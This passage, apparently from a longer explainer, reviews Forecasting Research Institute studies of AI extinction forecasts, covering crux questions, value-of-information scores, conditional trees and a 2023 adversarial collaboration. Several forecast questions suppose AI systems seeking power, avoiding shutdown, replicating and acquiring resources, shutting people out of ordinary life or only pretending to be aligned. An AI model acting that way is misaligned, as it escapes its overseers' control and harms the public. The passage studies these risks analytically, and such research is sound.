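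The 2040 exam question is the most informative about the low forecasts. In the exam, three interviewers would question a machine and three graduate students for two hours, choosing questions meant to favour the humans, and the machine would have to outscore at least two of the students. The superforecasters thought this slightly more likely than not, and on average it would not change their extinction forecasts. The ceiling on relative risk doesn't explain this, because an event with a 53% probability could still nearly double a forecast. So doubt that machines will match human intellect by 2040 can't explain much of why these eight people's forecasts are low. The experts gave the event a similar probability, but it would raise their forecasts by 40%.

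Both groups ranked "AI shuts people out of ordinary life" first among the questions for 2030, and both found the question about the shutdown of a power-seeking AI fairly informative. They disagreed almost completely about autonomous purchasing, one of the two questions drawn at random from the bottom half. It ranked last with the superforecasters but second among the experts' questions for 2030.

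The experts also expected to learn far more from questions resolving after 2030, which had an average POM VOI of 5.9%, than from those resolving in 2030, which averaged 0.63%. The difference is statistically significant (p = .043) and holds when any one question or respondent is removed, making it one of the study's firmer results. The superforecasters' averages hardly differed, at 1.2% for 2030 and 1.5% for later questions. Even the best 2030 question would reduce the experts' uncertainty by only about 1% and the superforecasters' by under 4%. If these ratings are roughly right, people on both sides could learn the answers to all the 2030 questions and still hold about the same views.

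### How much depends on one respondent

The superforecasters' average relative risk of 13 for "AI shuts people out of ordinary life" comes mostly from one person. The group gave the event a 16% chance on average, and a single consistent forecaster with that probability can't have a relative risk above about 6. The group's average can exceed this limit because it combines people with very different views. The superforecaster from the scoring example, who gave the event a 0.5% chance, had a relative risk of 100. The other seven gave it an 18% chance on average, and their average relative risk was about 1. Three of them would not change their forecasts, and one would become less worried.

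The same respondent scored the question at 25% of maximum VOI, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without that one answer, the superforecasters' best question for 2030 would drop to the middle of the table.

These people may have been imagining different events, since the criteria allow two readings. Anyone who pictures a government using automated systems to enforce harsh rules will think the event fairly likely and not very informative about extinction, while anyone who pictures AI systems taking over the administration of a country will think it very unlikely and terrifying.

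A single strong opinion also explains why the question about a million deaths scored highest, and that question nearly dropped out of the study. In the one-minute round it already had the highest mean score of the later questions, but the team ranked questions by median at that stage, and one extreme answer has little effect on a median. The question returned only in the supplementary survey, and the final ranking used means.

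McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean by arguing that an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger population. This seems reasonable when the aim is to find the premises on which forecasts depend, since these belong to individuals and an average can easily hide them. But ranking questions by the mean describes the group poorly. The sensible next step would have been to ask the outlier what they had in mind.

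Different questions did well on other checks. The team re-ran the ranking many times on resampled answers, and among superforecasters the power-seeking question beat its rivals in 87% of comparisons, more than any other question. The team also rescaled each person's scores because some people gave high scores to everything. The pathogen question did well on this measure. Superforecasters agreed more that it was informative than they did for any other question, although none of them scored it above 5.2%.

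The question about high spending and political neglect had an average score of 10% among the experts but was ordinary after the rescaling, so its high average probably reflects one or two experts who gave high scores in general. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the team found no significant difference between any two questions in either group, so the order of the rows in the table is a rough guide at best.

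### The dispute over "no aligned AGI"

The experts and superforecasters differed most in how informative they expected it to be to learn whether aligned AGI will exist by 2070. On average, the experts expected the answer to remove 14.7% of their uncertainty about extinction, and the superforecasters expected it to remove 0.37%. Because of the question's wording, the superforecasters' low figure could have an explanation other than a belief that alignment doesn't matter.

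The question resolves positively if no AI system meets all four of its conditions by 2070. The system must score at least 75% in every subject of a broad exam and 90% overall, solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on its first attempt, and do well on the best available alignment tests. Leading safety researchers must also have a median confidence of at least 75% that the system is aligned and not just pretending to be. A positive resolution could therefore be alarming, if AGI exists but safety researchers don't trust it enough, or reassuring, if nobody has built AGI.

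McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have thought mainly of the second possibility. This question was the only one that lowered their average forecast.

The two meanings can offset each other in one person's forecast. Suppose a superforecaster whose forecast is 0.25% sees a 24% chance that nobody builds AGI by 2070, in which case the risk is zero, and a 10% chance that AGI exists but is not aligned, in which case the risk is 0.7%. The question then has a 34% chance of resolving positively, and a positive answer lowers the forecast to about 0.2%, a relative risk of 0.8. These figures are close to the group's real averages. Yet this person would nearly triple their forecast on learning that AGI existed and was not aligned. The question's score is low because a positive answer could also mean that nobody had built AGI, which would lower the forecast to zero.

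So the superforecasters' low forecasts could still depend partly on a belief that alignment is easy, despite the 0.37%. To test that, the interviewer would have to ask for P(U) supposing that AGI exists and alignment has failed. An expert who takes the arrival of AGI almost for granted would already read the question in nearly this way, which would help explain why the experts found it so informative.

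An expert with the group's average numbers (a P(U) of 16.8%, a P(c) of 46% and a relative risk of 1.5) would score the question at about 5%. The mean of the six experts' individual scores is three times as high, so at least some of them must expect the answer to change their minds much more than the averages suggest.

### Against the forecasting platforms

Interviewing 24 people and writing dozens of questions is expensive, and public forecasting platforms already hold hundreds of questions about AI. To check whether the interviews were worth the expense, the team collected 265 of those questions, nearly all from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market. They chose ten that had attracted many users, and the superforecasters rated these by the same method as the interview questions.

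The superforecasters rated thirteen interview questions, nine of which scored higher than all ten platform questions. On average, the interview questions were nine times as informative among questions resolving by 2030 (p = .025) and eleven times as informative among later ones, though the later result was not statistically significant (p = .10). The best platform question, on whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%. Two popular questions, on whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess and whether AI could generate a full-length film, scored 0.00%.

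The comparison favors the interviews more than it appears to. Platform users choose questions that interest them in their own right, so it is unsurprising, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, that people trying to write informative questions do better. The interview questions had also been filtered, partly using earlier ratings from the same eight superforecasters, whereas the platform questions only had to be popular. The two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the platform questions. These scores probably understate what a typical unfiltered question would score, but they suggest that the filter explains some of the interview questions' advantage. A better test would be to have a few forecasters spend an afternoon writing questions, apply the same filter, and see whether questions from hour-long expert interviews still scored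 higher.

There is better evidence that the interviews raised subjects the platforms had neglected. Of the 21 experts, 15 named signs related to alignment and 10 named concrete harms. Alignment made up 20% of topic labels in the interview set and 12% in the platform set, while harms made up 20% and 7%, respectively. McCaslin also compared 31 alignment ideas from the interviews with the closest platform questions, and judged that existing questions wholly or mostly captured only two of them. This was one person's judgment, and she had conducted many of the interviews herself. Still, a premise can't appear in any ranking until someone turns it into a question, so wider coverage is valuable even if the scores are noisy.

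### Sixteen futures

A tree has to show what happens when several events occur together, but the ratings so far are for each question alone, and they can't simply be multiplied. For four of the questions, those about a million deaths, exclusion from ordinary life, power-seeking and pathogens, the superforecasters' average relative risks are 23, 13, 2.4 and 1.9. Their product is over 1,300, which would raise a forecast of 0.25% to more than 300%. The product is too high partly because of outliers and partly because the events overlap. Once AI has killed a million people, the news that a developer has shut down a power-seeking system is less surprising and raises the forecast less.

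The team therefore went back to the superforecasters in early 2024 with these four questions, and seven replied. Four yes-or-no questions make sixteen possible futures. Each person gave every future a probability, with the sixteen adding up to 100%, and then forecast the probability of extinction in that future. The form multiplied each pair of numbers and added the results to show the person the P(U) their answers implied. This calculation is the identity from the dependence test, with sixteen parts instead of two.

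The averaged answers implied a P(U) of 0.94%. That forecast would fall to about 0.3% (0.3 times as high) if none of the four events happened and rise to about 10% (10.7 times as high) if all four did. The published diagram simplifies the tree to two of the questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that experts will judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and that AI will also have killed over a million people and met a weak response. If both happened, their forecast would be 6.21%.

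Even in the worst of the sixteen futures, the superforecasters would on average be less worried than the experts already are. In that future, AI has killed a million people, and a panel has found that two years of global response barely reduced the chance of a repeat. The superforecasters' average forecast would rise from 0.94% to about 10%, most of the way to the experts' current 16.8%. The tree can't show how much of that rise comes from lost faith in the world's ability to respond to disasters, because the question about a million deaths combines the deaths with the weak response. To separate the two, the team would have needed a forecast for a future in which the deaths occur and the world responds well.

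The exact numbers are not robust. The baseline of 0.94% is nearly four times the main survey's 0.25%, largely because one superforecaster had moved from 1% to 4.2% in the meantime. That forecast alone contributes 0.6 percentage points to the seven-person average, so the tree largely reflects one person's views.

The experts did not do this exercise because the team thought it too laborious for them. The published diagram for the experts multiplies the group's average P(U) by the average relative risk for each of three questions separately. It shows the experts' forecast nearly doubling if AI shuts people out of ordinary life by 2030.

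Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary, found this surprising, since a frightening incident might also push governments to act and make extinction less likely. FRI replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they might not expect this kind of harm to provoke a useful reaction, or might think it especially hard to recover from. It added that the worried participants in its sister project, many of them the same people, expected a series of deadly AI disasters to lower the risk. Another possible explanation is that some of those who rated the question assumed a weak response to the event. The expert who proposed it in an interview had included one, but the final criteria left it out.

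### After publication

McCaslin and colleagues posted the ultimate question and four of the indicators on Metaculus in August 2024, along with pairs of conditional questions linking them, and put similar questions on Manifold. They hoped to test the ratings with larger crowds, but few people took part. On Metaculus, lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024) had 76 forecasters and a forecast of 2% in October 2025. That was eight times the superforecasters' original average and an eighth of the experts'.

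The indicator questions drew even fewer forecasters on Metaculus. *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, the site's version of "AI shuts people out of ordinary life", had 16 forecasters in January 2025. Their forecast was 7.9%, half the superforecasters' figure and about a fifth of the experts'. *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, on power-seeking, was at 70% in October 2024 with 12 forecasters, well above both groups. *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double* (2024) reached 40% in September 2025, but with only 29 forecasters it was easily shifted, and it had moved by 20 percentage points in a single week.

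The fourth indicator, Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), stood at 69% in December 2024 and had risen to 80% by October 2025. This is the probability of a weak response if the deaths occur, so we can't compare it with the superforecasters' 6%, which is the probability that both the deaths and the weak response occur.

Manifold's probabilities for these questions are inconsistent. In May 2026, *Conditional on the following events* put extinction at 34% if AI shuts people out of ordinary life and 8% if it doesn't. *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* gave that event a 34% chance in December 2025, which implies an overall extinction probability of about 17%. The same conditional market put extinction at 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and 13% if they don't. *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* gave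 a shutdown a 66% chance in May 2025, which implies an overall extinction probability of about 34%. The probabilities date from different months, which may explain some of the gap, but the conditional market had apparently attracted only two traders, so nobody had much reason to correct it.

Researchers have used the idea of searching for cruxes more widely than these questions. McCaslin and colleagues mention a trial of conditional trees on baseball games, where forecasters quickly find out whether they were right. More recently, Dai and colleagues used VOI to score cruxes written by language models, and *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) compares ways of extracting a model's cruxes from its forecasts of basketball games and Metaculus events.

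The strongest check on the AI questions will be possible only after the 2030 questions have resolved. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking participants for a new P(U) then and comparing it with the figure each person said they would move to. This would show whether the ratings predicted real changes of mind, but not whether those changes were justified.

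## What happened when skeptics and concerned experts looked for cruxes together?

McCaslin and colleagues questioned people one at a time, so participants couldn't challenge one another about events they had dismissed. In a related project in April and May 2023, FRI paired people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely with people who thought it quite likely, and asked them to look for cruxes together. FRI borrowed the format from *adversarial collaboration*, a procedure psychologists had developed for scientific disputes.

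### Agreeing on a test in advance

In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traced the idea to a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and then obtain that result. Within minutes she would explain convincingly why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she tested his theory.

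When people agree to a test, they reason forward from their theory and can't see how it could produce the unwelcome result. Once they have the result, they can work backward and much more easily find a small change to the theory that would explain it. Kahneman called this advantage the "15 IQ point benefit".

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a protocol that allows for this:

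1. Instead of writing a critique, propose a joint study, with a colleague whom both sides trust as arbiter.
2. Agree on a first experiment. Each side names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and says how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down.
3. If the sides dispute unpublished data, include a replication.
4. Accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more.
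5. Write a single article, with separate discussions of limited length if disagreement remains.
6. Leave the data with the arbiter, who may publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate.
7. Work quickly, to agreed deadlines.
8. Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish.

Their own dispute was about Linda, a fictional woman who is outspoken and politically active. Most people judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which can't be right. Ralph Hertwig thought people were misreading the word "and". He expected clearer wording to remove the error when people estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description. In the first experiment, participants still put the number of bank tellers at 25 on average and the number who were bank tellers "and are" active feminists at 40. Hertwig then proposed dropping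 an unrelated item from the questionnaire, and the error disappeared with his wording. Kahneman proposed adding several unrelated items, and the error returned. They ended the project still disagreeing about what the results meant.

A *double crux* conversation is a less formal way to do something similar. Duncan Sabien described it in *Double crux* (2017) for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques. Two people pick a disagreement and make it concrete enough to tell who is right. Each then looks for statements where learning they were wrong would change their mind about the disagreement. If both name the same statement and disagree about whether it is true, they have found a double crux. They imagine it settled each way to check that their views would change. Then they argue about that statement instead, repeating the process until they reach something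 they can look up or test.

This is the dependence test, carried out by two people at once. Premise D is a double crux for Felix and Greta, from the discussion of scoring, because they disagree about D and would give the same forecast if they knew whether it was true. But two people's forecasts may each depend on some premise without depending on the same one.

There is little evidence about how well the conversation works. A handbook version, Sabien's *Double Crux*, is labelled preliminary. One commenter on the original online post suspected that the crux itself contributes little, and that the method works mainly by giving people something to do other than try to win.

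### Eight weeks in 2023

FRI chose eleven skeptics from its 2022 tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and FRI expected their forecasts to be above 10%. To find them, FRI started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

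The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarized each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls, and participants continued the arguments on an online forum. Participants and researchers together produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the team turned about eleven of the best into forecasting questions, for a total of 33, and participants spent about ten minutes on each question. The team also asked four questions with more rigorous criteria and gave participants about an hour for each.

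The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. As extra work, the skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century could be the most important in history, and most attended three question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. They therefore had more guided exposure to the case for concern than the concerned group had to the case against it.

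FRI's version contains only the first half of Kahneman's procedure. Participants said in advance what would change their minds, but nobody could run the experiment, because most of the questions won't resolve until 2030.

### Small changes, mostly for outside reasons

The median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, though the skeptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The median concerned participant's forecast fell from 25% to 20%. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them.

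These changes had little to do with the other side's arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who became less worried gave as a reason that politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arrived, a fifth had come to think that AI might take over without causing an existential catastrophe as the project defined it, and the sixth gave no reason.

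Concerned participants had often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but some revised their forecasts a lot when governments merely began to take an interest. These forecasters seem to have underestimated how much they would change their minds, whereas Treisman and Kahneman had overestimated it.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The 2024 report's subtitle mentioned "the Potential and Pitfalls of Adversarial Collaboration", while the article's subtitle mentions only the "limits" of adversarial collaboration.

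### The strongest convergent crux

The question that did most to bring the two sides together was about dangerous capabilities. It resolves positively if METR, which tests AI systems for them, or a similar group concludes by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every skeptic with every concerned participant, and for 49 of the 121 pairs, one of the two versions of this question was the best convergent crux. No other question was best for more than seven pairs.

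The median skeptic gave a positive finding a 1% chance and would raise their catastrophe forecast from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would lower their catastrophe forecast from 25% to about 23% if it didn't happen. The concerned group disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. One participant would have added ten percentage points to their forecast because powerful AI would be closer. Another would have been less worried, since the finding would show that evaluators were good enough to catch the problem. A third thought these two considerations might cancel out.

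A skeptic, James, pointed out that the models might only barely have the three abilities, and that the criteria don't require them to hurt anyone. The criteria also don't fully specify how hard a model must be to shut down. A model could rent servers from several companies so that one copy survives if another is deleted, which is much easier than breaking into secure data centers and hiding there. Someone who pictures a model on rented servers has less reason to be alarmed.

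To see how much the answer would narrow the disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues look at the pair with the median score: a skeptic whose forecast is 0.2% and a concerned participant whose forecast is 22.9%. They are given the aliases Blake and Yael, respectively.

| | Chance of a positive finding | Forecast now | Forecast if positive | Forecast if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
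| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

A negative finding would narrow the gap between their forecasts, and a positive one would widen it because Yael would become much more worried while Blake's forecast would hardly change. The compromise probability of a positive finding is about 22%, so the negative case gets more weight, and the expected gap on FRI's logarithmic scale shrinks by 5.35%.

Weighting the two outcomes directly gives an expected gap of about 21.7 percentage points, down from 22.7, so the question closes about one point of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues report a fall of about 1.2 points, to 21.48, apparently because they took 5.35% off 22.7, but that percentage applies to the logarithmic gap.

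Nearly all of that convergence depends on Blake being right about how likely the finding is. The logarithmic gap should shrink by almost 10% if we use Blake's 15%, but stay about the same if we use Yael's 31.5%. Yael's present forecast already allows for both answers, so Yael has no reason to expect to become less worried on average. Blake thinks the alarming answer is less likely, and therefore expects Yael to become less worried. Blake's own forecast would hardly change whichever answer came back, so we learn very little from the project's best crux about why that forecast is so low.

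Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single near-term crux could explain about 5–10% of the disagreement. They didn't ask people for forecasts that assumed several cruxes had resolved together, so nobody knows how much the whole set could explain. They also suggest that when people disagree a lot, there probably isn't a single question that would bring them much closer, because otherwise they would already disagree less. That doesn't follow, because a question can't reduce a disagreement until someone answers it. Felix and Greta disagree by a factor of about fifty, and the answer to one question would remove their whole disagreement. The deadline better explains why each crux accounts for so little, since most of the risk that people were forecasting lies after 2030, and so does most of the evidence.

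### Each side had its own cruxes

The next table gives group medians for some of the questions. The researchers calculated each median separately, so a row can mix answers from different people. The last column gives VOD for the median pair as a percentage of its maximum, and is negative for divergent cruxes.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: P(c) | Forecast if it happens | POM VOI | Concerned: P(c) | Forecast if it happens | POM VOI | POM VOD |
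|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 5% | 1% | 1.15% | 30% | 28% | 0.43% | 0.57% |
| Evaluators find the three dangerous capabilities | 1% | 1% | 0.90% | 25% | 25% | 1.35% | 5.35% |
| Superforecasters expect technology that could kill everyone | 20% | 0.75% | 0.45% | 40% | 25% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their forecasts | 3% | 0.1% | 0.00% | 20% | 6% | 2.43% | −10.33% |
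| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 0.00% | 11.5% | 40% | 2.04% | 2.11% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 5% | 2% | 1.51% | −1.95% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.1% | 0.00% | 25% | 25% | 0.00% | 0.09% |

The skeptics learned most from questions about lethal technology and about AI seeking or using power, while the concerned group learned most from questions about alignment. The conditional-tree study found a similar split.

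Some familiar subjects of debate scored zero for the median person in both groups, including economic growth, a legal requirement to test AI systems before release, and whether AI would become a partisan issue in the United States. The wording of the questions may explain some of these zeros. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems tend to seek resources and protect themselves whatever their final goals, a tendency known as *instrumental convergence*. But a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of it scored zero. One participant thought such examples would be too easy to produce to mean much.

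A question can also score zero for the median person and still be a major crux for some individuals. The skeptics' best near-term question as a group had a median score of 1.15%, but the median score for each skeptic's own best question was 9.5%, about eight times as high. For the concerned group, the figures were 2.4% and 5.3%, only about a twofold difference. Picking each person's highest score from more than thirty rough ones inflates the result in both groups, but the larger gap among the skeptics suggests that they had fewer cruxes in common, so a group ranking misses many of them.

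### "Will people like me change their minds?"

Each side's most informative question for 2030 was whether its own experts would have changed their forecasts. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, up from about 0.4% in 2022. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would have halved their forecasts.

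Both sides cared less about the other side's experts than about their own. The concerned group would learn something if superforecasters became worried, but the median skeptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers became less worried. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question said they would not change their forecasts. One of them, Gus, explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so a change in their views would matter only if they had good reasons for it.

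The participants may have treated a change in their peers' views as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely than that they simply wanted to agree with their peers. Such an inference would be sensible, but it makes these questions a poor way to find the premise on which a forecast depends. A skeptic who expects to follow other superforecasters hasn't said what evidence would persuade any of them, so an interviewer would have to ask what the skeptic imagines they learned.

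Even then, the median skeptic would move only to 1%. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters themselves, so they were imagining that half of their peers had reached at least 5% while they had not.

### Questions that would widen the gap

The question about alignment researchers was also the strongest divergent crux. The median pair here is Riley, a concerned participant whose forecast is 30%, and Claire, a skeptic whose forecast is one in a billion. Riley thinks there is a 20% chance that the researchers will halve their forecasts. Riley's own forecast would drop to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire gives it a 1% chance and would stay at one in a billion either way.

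Their compromise probability is just under 5%, so the calculation gives about 95% of the weight to the case in which Riley becomes more worried. The expected gap grows by about 10%, almost entirely because of the skeptic's estimate of how likely the event is, as with Blake and Yael. If the calculation used Riley's own estimate of 20%, the gap would hardly change.

This explains much of the ranking. Because the skeptics' forecasts barely moved, the score mostly depends on whether they expected the concerned group to get good news or bad news. The skeptics thought most events unlikely, whether reassuring or alarming, and their median probability was lower than the concerned group's in 30 of the 37 sets of forecasts. When they doubted bad news, such as the evaluators' finding, they expected the concerned group to become less worried, so the question counted as convergent. Questions where they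 doubted good news counted as divergent, because they expected the concerned group to become more worried.

Another example is a set of American AI policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The concerned group put the chance of adoption at 65%, and the skeptics put it at 15%. All the concerned participants would have been less worried if the policies were adopted, while the median skeptic would not have changed their forecast. The question would therefore widen the gap by about 7%, although neither side thought the policies would do harm.

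Participants also disagreed about whether an event was good or bad news. One of the in-depth questions asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten of the 22 participants would have become more worried if it did, eight less worried, and four neither. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Each view had supporters among both the skeptics and the concerned experts.

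### Red flags and green flags

None of the skeptics' red flags would move the median skeptic far. The two AI disasters with growing death tolls would raise the median forecast only to 1.3%, and the evaluators' finding would raise it to 1%. If an AI system acting on its own swung a democratic election, the forecast would rise to 1% or 1.5% (Rosenberg and colleagues give both figures).

The limit on relative risk doesn't explain why these changes are so small, because a consistent forecaster at 0.1% who gives the disasters a 0.2% chance could go as high as 50% if they happened. The median skeptic could have said that such disasters would prove them badly wrong, but didn't. So the typical skeptic's low forecast doesn't depend on the belief that AI won't seriously harm people by 2030. Something else must make extinction or permanent collapse seem unlikely to them, even after AI has twice killed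 many people.

The skeptics' green flags were events that would slow AI down. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, the median forecast would halve to 0.05%. An enforced six-month international pause would lower it only to 0.09%.

The concerned group's forecasts were much easier to move. Their median was 25%. It would rise to 40% if major powers fought a declared war that lasted at least a year. It would fall to 2% if there were a theoretical solution to alignment accepted by most people who had thought carefully about it, and to 8% if there were an AI model that would never describe violence, whatever anyone typed. The criteria for that last event required robust theoretical reasoning that the model would never fail, and several participants said this would mean researchers had come to understand such models far better.

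The alignment question is close to a dependence test for the high forecasts. If the alignment problem has a solution, the median concerned participant's risk estimate falls by more than 90%. However, the concerned group would choose the panel that decides whether the solution works, so the drop may mainly reflect participants' trust in that panel. Still, the project found a premise on which the concerned group's forecasts plausibly depend, and it found nothing comparable for the skeptics.

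Some of these answers were fragile. On the question about the two disasters, the concerned group's median forecast if the disasters happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on it, which made it a red flag, but 17% when they spent an hour, which made it a green flag.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

Some readers had blamed the lack of agreement in the 2022 tournament on poor engagement. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't long enough to absorb them. FRI designed the 2023 project partly to test this explanation.

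At the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each side. The two groups' lists largely matched. For the skeptics' side, both groups wrote that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for risk is mostly theoretical, and that people would respond to the danger. For the concerned side, both wrote that progress is fast, that alignment is difficult, and that companies have reasons to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. They call the evidence for this "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion.

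"Moderate" is closer to the truth, because the lists don't match completely. In their own answers, skeptics said there is little evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and 2100 is too soon even if dangerous AI arrives eventually. Neither theme is among those the researchers drew from the concerned group's summaries of the skeptics' views. Some concerned participants did mention delays in putting AI to use, so they hadn't missed the second point entirely. But Rosenberg and colleagues name the timing of very powerful AI and the goals it might develop among the main sources of disagreement.

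In their summaries, the skeptics were also much more likely than the concerned group to say that one of the best arguments for concern is that we should be cautious about a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely. That is a reason to act on a 1% risk, but it doesn't support a forecast of 25%.

Lists of arguments are a weak test of understanding, for the same reason that asking people for their reasons doesn't show what their forecasts depend on. Blake could describe all of Yael's arguments and still not know which of them, if refuted, would change Yael's mind. A better test would have been to ask Blake to predict Yael's conditional forecasts and compare the predictions with the real ones. The lists also describe groups, and two groups' lists can match even if several individuals misunderstood the other side. Some participants did complain that the other side misunderstood their arguments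 or had its facts wrong.

The typical skeptic spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject, with reading and experts chosen to present the case for concern, and the skeptics' median forecast moved by 0.02 percentage points. This makes it hard to believe that their forecasts were low simply because they hadn't heard the arguments.

### Who took part

Peter McCluskey, a critic of the 2022 tournament who took part in it, noticed nobody there with substantial expertise in machine learning. Rosenberg and colleagues reply that the concerned group in 2023 were domain experts whom Open Philanthropy staff had recommended or approved, and that outside specialists answered the skeptics' questions.

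This reply makes it more likely that the skeptics heard a good version of the case for concern, but it doesn't address who the skeptics were. Nine of the eleven were generalists, and some said they were out of their depth on technical questions. Many machine-learning researchers also think an AI catastrophe very unlikely, and they might have named more specific cruxes. As in the conditional-tree study, nobody can separate the effect of being worried from the effect of being a specialist.

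Open Philanthropy, the funder, gave money to reduce risks from AI, and its staff recommended people whose case for concern they found persuasive. Those people may share premises that other worried researchers would reject. The funder's researchers would also decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe, which counts only if more than 80% of a panel of them agree. Recruiting through the funder makes sense if the aim is to present skeptics with one well-developed view, but it makes the 25% median weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe.

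The skeptics were also an unusual group, because their forecasts were still below 1% after the 2022 tournament. People who had changed their minds easily would not have qualified, so the project probably underestimates how far a new group of skeptics would move.

FRI deliberately kept the number of participants small so that each would have time, a moderator and regular calls, which would have been difficult with hundreds of people. As a result, most of the rankings are unreliable. Rosenberg and colleagues found that a few of the top questions stayed near the top when they allowed for chance, but they couldn't confidently rank many of the others.

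### Adversarial collaborations in other fields

People rarely change sides in any field. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their views, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. None said that the results had favored the other side.

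These figures probably make the method look better than it is. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished one. Tetlock has promoted adversarial collaboration for years and was also one of the researchers on FRI's project. Still, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, and most thought the work was better than their usual research. By the survey's loose standard, FRI's participants did well, since 15 of the 22 changed their forecasts for reasons other than correcting a typo, although the changes were very small.

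Kahneman thought this was normal. He retracted a chapter of his book after psychologists failed to replicate many of the studies in it, and then noticed that he still held every important opinion the studies had seemed to support. In his view, people believe their reasons because they already believe the conclusion. If that is true of the skeptics, refuting any premise they name may not change their forecasts much, even if they sincerely say it would.

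Kahneman considered his work with Gary Klein, who studies expert intuition, the most satisfying of his adversarial collaborations. Over six or seven years, they agreed on three conditions under which people should trust an expert's intuition, though Kahneman remained doubtful of experts, whom Klein still admired. FRI's participants had only eight weeks, and Rosenberg and colleagues wonder whether fewer people, working together for longer and meeting in person, would make more progress.

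Researchers are also trying to make such projects easier to run. The University of Pennsylvania's Adversarial Collaboration Project supports scholars who want to work with their opponents. Barbara Mellers, who arbitrated the Linda dispute, has since used AI in the process with Yuan and a large team of colleagues, as they describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. AI could at least take over some of the arbiter's record-keeping, which Kahneman found essential.

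Consciousness researchers have trouble finding an experiment about which all of their theories make a prediction, because several of the theories explain different things. More time or better records won't solve this problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from one collaboration between these researchers, warns that the search for common ground can lead them to test a side issue instead of the heart of a theory. Some theories then need extra assumptions to make any prediction, and their supporters have little confidence in it. FRI's participants faced a similar difficulty, because they needed events that both sides would find informative and that could happen by 2030. The skeptics' reasons for thinking humanity would survive until 2100 may have had few consequences that anyone could check so soon.

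## What do low forecasts of AI catastrophe turn out to rest on?

If the skeptics' reasons had few consequences that anyone could check by 2030, their longer-term views should be examined next. At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues surveyed both groups about AI's effects over the rest of the century and the next thousand years. They also sorted the written arguments about catastrophe and found that most were about four premises: AI won't become capable enough in time, few AI systems would have goals that involve killing everyone, killing everyone will remain very hard, and society will respond well. Many skeptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments in general.

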